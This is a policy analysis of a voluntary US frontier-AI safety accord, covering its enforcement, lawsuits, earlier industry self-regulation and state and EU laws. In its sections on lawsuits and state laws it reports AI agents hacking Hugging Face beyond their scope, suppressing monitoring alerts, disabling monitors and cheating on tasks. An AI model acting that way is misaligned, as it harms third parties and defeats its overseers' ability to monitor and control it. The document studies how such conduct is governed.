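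If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, Clayton could call its chief executive, complain in public or tell Trump, but he could not fine the company or order it to stop training. A call from the White House may be quite effective with executives who value their access to the president. Its effect depends, however, on whether Trump is annoyed with that company, and he has taken money or sponsorship from several of the companies.

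For now, the Force coordinates the accord but does not supervise it. That could change after February if the report recommends legal powers and Congress grants them, but the aim of preventing overregulation makes this less likely.

### An intelligence chief as overseer

Clayton's job has advantages as a base for this work. The worst incidents so far have been computer intrusions, and the intelligence agencies have some of the government's best specialists in those. They also know things about foreign hackers that an ordinary regulator does not. At the December meeting, officials and companies discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on the security of encryption, and repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Few agencies outside intelligence could make that judgment. A company may also be more willing to describe a dangerous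 weakness to people who are used to keeping secrets.

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience with auditors, disclosure rules and companies reluctant to accept either. Daws reports that he may let AI companies form a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards. A well-known example in finance is FINRA, which writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A similar organization for AI would be much stricter than the accord. But the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If an AI organization lacked that legal backing, companies could leave it, as they can leave the accord.

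The habits of intelligence work suit the rest of the job less well. The accord is supposed to earn the public's trust, and the public can't judge a safety record it never sees. Incident reports may also contain data about ordinary users, such as the pictures that OpenAI's agents uploaded, and Americans have reason to be uneasy about sending such data to an office that coordinates spying. The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, where Michael works, are also potential customers for the most capable models, so they might be reluctant to delay one they wanted to use.

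A technical agency would be better at judging whether a monitor or a test works. The Commerce Department has a center for evaluating frontier models, but none of the Force's four leaders comes from that department. The center can't compel companies to cooperate, so if it were in charge, it could ask them better questions but couldn't make them answer. The FTC can investigate a company that misleads its customers, but it has no special expertise in alignment, and an agent could damage a stranger's servers during a test without the company having misled any customer.

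Clayton's office seems well suited to receive urgent warnings about hacking and weapons, but poorly suited to judge whether companies are keeping the accord. That job requires published findings, engineers who can test the controls and a legal right to the records. The FTC has some of the legal powers it would need, and its chairman is already a vice chair of the Force, so the administration could have it lead the audits without waiting for Congress and lend it the Commerce Department's engineers.

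## What holds the companies to their promises

Trump's phrase "morally binding" fairly describes the accord's legal status. Congress did not pass the accord and no agency issued it, so it is neither a statute nor a regulation. It is probably not a contract either, because a contract normally requires an exchange and the government promised the companies nothing in return. The text also gives customers and the public no right to sue. A company that never hired an auditor would violate the accord, but it would not be breaking the law.

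A company that breaks the agreement faces consequences only from people who react badly to the news or from older laws that happen to cover the same conduct.

### What a broken promise could cost

Businesses give AI agents access to their files and networks, so they have good reason to avoid a developer known for losing control of its agents. But customers can react only to failures they hear about, and they may blame AI in general instead of the company at fault. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying "every major AI lab" had the same problem. If the public agrees, careful companies will share the blame for a careless rival's failures.

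Investors have a more direct interest. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned potential shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". It also warned that errors or misalignment could do more harm as models act more autonomously. Investors who take these warnings seriously might pay less for shares in a company with weak controls. But they also profit when the company releases a model before its rivals do, so a safeguard that delays a launch could hurt the share price more than a breach nobody hears about.

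Employees may have the most informal power. Few people can train a frontier model, rivals are eager to hire them, and they learn about a skipped safeguard before any outsider does. In 2023, OpenAI employees' threat to leave brought Altman back as chief executive within days. But a complaint about one unmonitored test is unlikely to unite a whole company in the same way.

The White House can put pressure on a company that sells to the government, if the president wants to. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who use AI for harm. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

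Congress may become the bigger worry for the companies. Democrats won back control in November, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they are stressing the need to regulate AI. Companies often keep voluntary promises hoping to avoid stricter laws, so the election probably did more to encourage compliance than anything in the accord's text.

### When keeping a promise pays

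Suppose that a company cares only about money. It will keep a promise if:

**chance of detection × penalty > saving from skipping the safeguard**

The penalty includes fines and everything else the company loses when the breach comes out, such as customers and staff. The saving includes any time the company gains.

In an example with invented figures, a safeguard costs a company $40 million a year. If the company skips it, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out, which would cost the company $200 million. The expected cost of skipping is therefore $20 million, half of what the company saves, so it skips the safeguard.

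| Invented example | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost of skipping | Saving | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| The auditor publishes its findings | 30% | $200 million | $60 million | $40 million | Yes |
| A $300 million fine, but no publication | 10% | $500 million | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
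| The auditor publishes, but skipping brings a $500 million launch forward | 30% | $200 million | $60 million | $540 million | No |

In the last case, complying would be more profitable than not complying only if the penalty exceeded $1.8 billion. The staff and computers needed for a safeguard may cost little compared with the value of reaching the market first.

The accord mainly raises the chance that someone inside a company discovers its breaches, since it does not require the company to report them to outsiders. A company could therefore detect far more of its own breaches without facing greater consequences for them.

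Real executives are less calculating than this, and nobody knows the true probabilities. Several of the people who signed the accord seem worried about the technology. But these calculations matter most at a company that is short of money or falling behind, where good intentions are hardest to keep.

The example so far leaves out the harm to other people. Suppose skipping the safeguard also raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and such an accident would do $5 billion of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $100 million, so society is better off if the company spends the $40 million on the safeguard. But the safeguard is worth the money to the company only if victims can make the company pay for the damage.

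If victims could recover all their losses, the company's expected cost in the starting case would rise from $20 million to $120 million. If they could recover a tenth, it would rise to only $30 million, and the company would still skip the safeguard. The company would comply only if victims could recover more than a fifth.

### How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, even if no law required the company to make it. The FTC has used this ban since the 1990s against companies that published a privacy policy and then ignored it.

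The process can be slow. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order that required regular outside assessments of its privacy program. The $5 billion fine in 2019 was for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so a company that breaks a promise tends to pay a substantial amount only if it does so again. The outside assessments did not help much. The accounting firm PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls for 2015 to 2017, a period when the company knew about the Cambridge Analytica data leak and had not told the public.

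Much of the accord is too vague for a deception case, because people can honestly disagree about whether a control is "robust". A claim to have an external auditor is much easier to test. If a company told its customers in January that it had hired one when it had not, the FTC would have a strong case. A company that failed to hire an auditor and kept quiet about it would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep its promise or let customers go on believing it had done so.

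The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, although it isn't on Trump's list. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation the day after the signing. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) revealed that the agency sent both companies demands for documents on 14 October. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wants marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards, which would let its staff compare what the companies told customers with what was happening inside. It also plans to make executives testify.

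Securities law similarly bars companies from misleading investors about facts that would matter to their decisions, and shareholders who lose money as a result can sue. They usually have to prove that executives knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Courts often dismiss cases about general statements such as "we are committed to safety", reasoning that no sensible investor relies on them.

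Specific warnings about risk can be more dangerous for a company. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. An AI company whose agents have broken into other people's systems would take a similar risk if it told investors only that such break-ins could happen.

The accord could also become evidence in a negligence suit, in which a victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. A developer would find it harder to argue that outside audits are excessive after its chief executive had promised them at the White House. A court might still decide that the company had promised more care than the law requires.

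Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. Hand later proposed requiring a precaution when it costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. By that test, the company in the invented example would be negligent, because it saved $40 million and exposed strangers to $100 million of expected damage.

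A company that is sued could also use the accord in its defense. If it has set up all four layers, it will present them as proof of care, even if its auditor saw very little. Lawyers tend to advise companies to make vague promises because precise ones are easier to use against them, which may partly explain the accord's wording.

### The lawsuits

On 29 September, the day of the signing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. LASST is suing over its own losses, not on behalf of a group of victims, though Duball calls the case a class action. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is not seeking damages but wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to enter computer systems without authorization, directly or through its agents.

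Such break-ins are already illegal, but the court order lets a judge punish a company for disobeying it without waiting for somebody to bring and win a new case.

In its suit against OpenAI, LASST relies on a California law against "knowingly" entering a computer system without permission or causing this to happen. A newer state law, in force since January, prevents developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but OpenAI can still argue that nobody at the company knew the agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST cites evidence that some of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The judge may have to decide whether an agent's reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely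 without merit".

LASST also has to show that the hack injured LASST. It points to dozens of hours that its staff spent briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

Hugging Face could easily show an injury. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, for "structural reasons". A company that earns its revenue from AI developers may not want to sue one of the largest. If so, lawsuits will be a weak deterrent when the victim is another AI company.

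California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the case that bears most directly on safety promises. His suit of 16 November alleges that OpenAI's statements about safety and security were deceptive. He argues that OpenAI was developing models that cheated on tasks, tried to deceive their monitors and attacked other organizations (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls dangerous. The Straits Times quotes him calling the Hugging Face hack "only one of 80 known incidents".

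OpenAI answered that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misalignment and that Bonta appeared to be singling it out. Other companies have disclosed attacks by their models, but this does not make OpenAI's statements more accurate.

Its point about transparency is better. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He would have had less evidence if OpenAI had kept this discovery to itself. Lawsuits that draw on voluntary disclosures can discourage companies from making them, unless the law also requires disclosure.

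Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits want to go much further. On 12 November they sued every signatory except Nvidia, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones
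- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, AI that is broadly as capable as people
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits have a stronger case on hacking, which is already a crime, than on self-improvement, which no California law plainly forbids. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. They rely heavily on the executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

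A judge would have to be very confident to halt much of a national industry under one state's unfair competition law. As of 13 November, the companies had not filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

Florida's request is more modest. The state sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and its Attorney General is also trying to hold Altman personally liable. In late September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. If the judge grants it, OpenAI will have to accept oversight similar to the accord's third layer in order to develop new models.

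Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division face plaintiffs who think they are developing AI too fast. Another lawsuit accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Antitrust lawyers will want to know what the rivals discuss at the accord's regular meetings on standards.

### What happened to earlier promises

Five of the six signatories, all except Musk's xAI, had already made AI safety promises to the White House. In July 2023 seven companies accepted eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and eight more companies joined that September.

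*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company may guard its secrets well and publish nothing about how it does so, so those zeros do not prove that the weights were unprotected. High scores also call for caution, since OpenAI received the highest, 83%, about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2023 testing commitments mainly covered the safety of products before release, so they hardly applied to the internal tests that led to the hack.

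The 2023 text at first covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have had to do anything. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The accord doesn't define "frontier models," which could create the same loophole.

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. After a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a program called Responsible Care. Their trade association required members to follow its codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but it did not require outside inspections or expel members that fell short.

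In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business and found that members improved more slowly than nonmembers. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

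A likely explanation is that membership improved a company's image whether or not it cleaned up its plants, so it attracted companies that needed a better image. The accord creates a similar incentive, because a company with weak controls gets the same White House photograph as one with strong controls. The chemical association eventually required outside certification, which the accord has in some form from the start. But King and Lenox could measure the chemical program's results because a law already required factories to report their emissions. Nobody could do the same study of the accord, since it creates no public record of incidents.

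The nuclear industry gives supporters of self-regulation a better example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect and rate each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the reports confidential but shares the ratings with the heads of the other utilities, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face peers who know about it. Ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

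In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The institute deserves only part of the credit, because government regulation also became stricter after the accident and owners could make more money from reliable reactors. The institute has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Neither the institute nor government inspectors had noticed the damage.

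Joseph Rees (1994) called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could ruin every utility that owned a reactor. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position, since the Hugging Face hack led to demands for restrictions on all of them. But utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so one could show another how to run its reactor without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers.

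| Condition | 2023 commitments | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Some testing of models; no check on compliance | Not required | Teams from the institute and other plants | An auditor the company can choose |
| Who learns of a failure | Depends on what companies publish | The company | The other utilities' chief executives | The company's board committee |
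| Cost of failing | None specified | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Pressure from peers and higher insurance costs | None specified |
| A federal regulator that can step in | None for AI | Yes, on pollution | Yes, and it can close a plant | None for AI |
| Direct competition between members | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |

The last two rows matter most for the comparison with nuclear power. When an operator ignored the institute, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down the reactor. It did so in 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticized the plant for years without getting it fixed. Its criticism had far more effect after the shutdown, when it took its complaints to the owner's board and the company's two top executives soon left.

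The accord has no such regulator behind it. The companies could still copy some of the institute's methods. For example, they could let their auditors share a rating of each company's controls with the other five, and an insurer could use the ratings to set premiums. Neither step would require the companies to reveal how their models work.

### The dispute over self-oversight

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach, telling the Associated Press that the only way to reduce AI's harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, because the American people suffer the consequences of their unsafe decisions. A Newsweek commentary argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern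 California, was also skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and warned that hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve.

The accord's defenders reply that voluntary steps are quicker to adopt and change than laws. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that new technology had made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". Zuckerberg said of the accord, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

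Companies can change their rules faster than Congress can pass a law. More than three years after the 2023 commitments, Congress still had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, while OpenAI changed its rules for responding to alarms within weeks of the Hugging Face hack. A detailed statute written in 2023 would probably have focused on what a chatbot might tell its users and barely covered agents that leave notes for each other on a server.

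But a company can weaken a voluntary rule as quickly as it can improve one. Congress could also write only the lasting duties, such as an independent audit, into law and leave the technical standards to an agency that can revise them every year.

Liability also has a weakness, because it usually comes after the damage. A court can order compensation for a company's broken server, but it may be able to do little after an attack on a power grid or the release of a biological weapon. Pascal is therefore right to ask for regulation as well as lawsuits.

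The race between developers is harder to fix than either. In the invented example, launching early was worth nine times the expected cost of getting caught, even with an auditor that published its findings. A company in that position would wait only if the penalty were very large or it had some assurance that its rivals would wait too.

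## The agreement beside binding law

A law can give a company that assurance, because the same law binds its rivals. Since January 2025, however, the Trump administration has removed federal AI rules and tried to stop the states from writing their own, so the accord could be seen as more deregulation. Deregulation can mean removing rules or preventing new ones, and the two need different evidence. Anyone can compare the law before and after a government removes a rule, but nobody knows for certain what would have passed if the government had not intervened.

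### Rules removed and rules prevented

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a Cold War law on industrial production to make AI developers report to the government. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to disclose the training run and share the results of its safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

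That removed a binding rule. The rule would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but it gave officials a legal claim to information that the Super Intelligence Force now has to request.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), aimed to reduce federal regulation of AI and discourage new state laws. It told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also called for a review of the FTC's past orders, and in December the FTC set aside an order that had banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews. The plan told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money. States could still pass "prudent laws", a term the plan did not define.

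Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 targeted only state laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome rules. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and this one did not stop New York's governor from signing a law on frontier models before the end of the month, California's from taking effect on 1 January, or Illinois from passing one in 2026.

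In March 2026 the White House published an outline of the federal AI law it wanted. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Congress had no plan for passing one and that Republicans disagreed about AI's effects on voters and children. An executive order on AI security followed in early June, and the voluntary framework followed in August.

| Action | Binding rules removed | New rules prevented |
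|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | The duty to report large training runs and test results | Any rules that agencies would have based on the order |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Told agencies to look for rules to repeal | Put financial pressure on states |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | None | Threatened lawsuits and loss of funding; three states have frontier laws anyway |
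| The accord, September 2026 | None | None directly |

### The bills in Congress

Congress can override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Semafor attributed the failure of that year's preemption effort to opposition among Republicans. The House's ban came with no federal safety rules for frontier models to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

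The 2026 proposals offered more federal regulation in exchange for preempting state laws. In early June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws for three years and make the states' frontier AI rules federal. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but advised against passing it until its sponsors narrowed the preemption and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

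Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a separate bill for frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 23 July 2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong audit rules. If Congress had passed it that summer, companies might already have had a legal duty to undergo audits when they promised them at the White House.

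But the House did not vote on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Senators were discussing a draft bill much stronger than the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a "duty of care") and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. In exchange, it would have overridden state AI laws. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election.

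### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

Later that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, co-sponsored the bill. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what the bill would have done:

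- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls that it could enforce.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would also have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

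A review before release would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face hack, because it had not been released. The incident reports would have been more useful, although 30 days is a long time when an agent is still active on someone's servers.

Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". He also cited the race with China. He said he was still working with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks.

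Cruz's complaint about haste was fair, because the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have skipped the usual debate and amendments. But he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, so he is well placed to give an AI safety bill a proper hearing. His complaint about the board's power is more substantial. A board that can stop a product worth billions should probably answer to a court, and Warner could add a right of appeal without giving up the rest of the bill.

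Because the Senate never voted, nobody knows how many members supported the bill. Warner said everyone he had spoken to in either party agreed on the need to act. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the same day for mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was more cautious and suggested that the industry might accept some form of certification. Schatz asked whether companies heading toward the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

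### Whether the accord is deregulation

The accord neither removes rules nor blocks new ones, but it could make a law less likely by giving politicians something to cite instead of passing one. House Speaker Mike Johnson did this when he praised the industry's statement of principles and promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", without committing to a bill.

However, the timing makes it hard to blame the accord for Congress's failure to act. The Senate talks had stalled before the executives' lunch, and Cruz objected before the White House published the text. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The House under Speaker Johnson had also left eleven bills waiting.

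Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which is more accurate than calling it deregulation. Trump opposes a federal law to prevent new rules, and the accord makes that position easier to defend. The accord would not stop Congress from passing a law if he dropped his opposition.

### The accord compared with four laws

The companies' promises look less impressive next to the laws that already apply to them. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year before the accord. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same basic template. The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of AI but sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

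| | The accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatory companies | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties require over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
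| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Not required by the Act |
| Outside audit | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit; companies must test models, and regulators can evaluate them |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay" |
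| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Fines, with a separate limit for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Starting date | Signed 29 September 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

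New York's law was originally stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators reduced the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and adopted California's revenue threshold.

American fines this small do little to deter companies of this size. The invented company in the earlier example saves $40 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 10% chance of getting caught, so a $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to its expected cost. If the company had €50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU could fine it up to €1.5 billion, raising its expected cost by as much as €150 million. The state laws' publication requirements are more likely to change its behavior than their fines, because outsiders can check the published documents, which raises the chance of getting caught.

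The laws also leave much of the detail to the companies. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework for its frontier models, but lets the company choose its own danger thresholds. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives its purpose as "to create more transparency" and states that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. California has therefore regulated self-oversight more than replaced it, by requiring companies to publish their rules and penalizing them for breaking those rules.

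The accord and state law also differ in which companies they cover. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch, but nobody signed the accord for Amazon. A state law covers a company as soon as it meets the thresholds, whether or not its chief executive wants to take part. The revenue threshold includes affiliates, so xAI cannot avoid the law by being a small part of SpaceX.

### Where the companies were already bound

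The Illinois law shows most clearly how a promise to undergo audits differs from a legal duty to do so. In the version the state Senate approved, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience with specialists in frontier safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state.

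The report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry them out. This resembles the accord's second layer, except that someone outside the company reads the report. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The laws also offer employees more than the agreement does. California and Illinois protect certain staff who report serious dangers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois law creates confidential channels for them. If such a law had covered OpenAI's two worried employees, they would have had another place to report their concerns after the executives turned them down.

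California law therefore already required any signatory that had trained a large enough model to publish its approach to catastrophic risks, explain how it uses outside assessors, and have internal arrangements for carrying out that approach. For these companies, the first two layers of the accord mostly repeat legal duties in vaguer language.

But the accord goes further in some respects. None of the four laws requires an independent board committee for AI safety. The companies also agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois starts requiring audits. Until then, the accord is the only one of these five documents that commits them to an external auditor.

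The accord also covers failures too small to count as catastrophic risks under the state laws, which set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The Hugging Face hack fell far below that threshold, but it plainly violated the kind of promise the companies made about hacking.

This difference also affects incident reporting. The Illinois text gives four definitions of a "critical safety incident". Three require physical injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. California's definition is nearly the same. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the Hugging Face hack met none of the four.

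The laws set reporting deadlines, but the hack might not have triggered them. The accord covers hacking but sets no reporting deadline. Europe's law may not fill this gap either, because it exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. Lawmakers could start improving on all of them by requiring companies to report any unauthorized entry into another organization's systems, regardless of the damage.

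The 10²⁶ threshold creates another gap. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, the new model could fall below the threshold without becoming any safer. The accord could still cover that model because it doesn't define "frontier models," although a company can evade an undefined term more easily than a fixed number.

### One national law or fifty state laws

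Companies and many members of Congress want one set of national rules. In a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork, since Illinois requires audits and the other two states do not.

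There are good reasons to prefer a federal law to separate state laws. A model trained in California is available in Texas within minutes, but Texans do not elect the California legislators whose laws may affect it. With each new state law, companies must also fill in another form, perhaps with its own definition of an incident.

The three state laws are similar, so complying with them is easier than complying with fifty different ones. A company that reports every critical incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and if it follows the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, it should have little trouble meeting all three states' deadlines. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford the lawyers. The burden could become much heavier if other states adopted conflicting definitions or each required a separate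 audit.

The states have also tried out rules that Congress could not agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the states to laboratories. Illinois's audits, for example, could show Congress what an audit costs and whether it finds anything. The paper also warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

Preemption does the most harm when the federal government has no rule to replace the state laws it displaces. If the House's ten-year ban had become law in 2025, California probably could not have enforced SB 53 in 2026. After the Hugging Face hack, the country would have had the accord and general laws on hacking and fraud, but no enforceable state safety framework for frontier models.

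Even a bill with federal rules can leave smaller gaps. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed two California laws that the June draft would have preempted, one of them only in part:

- AB 2013 makes AI developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have concentrated transparency duties on frontier developers.
- SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark images, audio and video made with AI. The draft would have had a federal agency develop voluntary standards instead.

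Exempting small developers from the first law is easy to defend. The second change would have replaced a binding rule with a voluntary one, and national uniformity would not have helped anyone trying to tell whether a video was fake.

Illinois found a better way to handle the overlap. Its bill lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule as compliance with its own if the federal rule requires incident reporting and independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The accord would not qualify because it doesn't require incident reporting. Illinois also barred its cities from regulating AI, but in the same act that created the state's rules.

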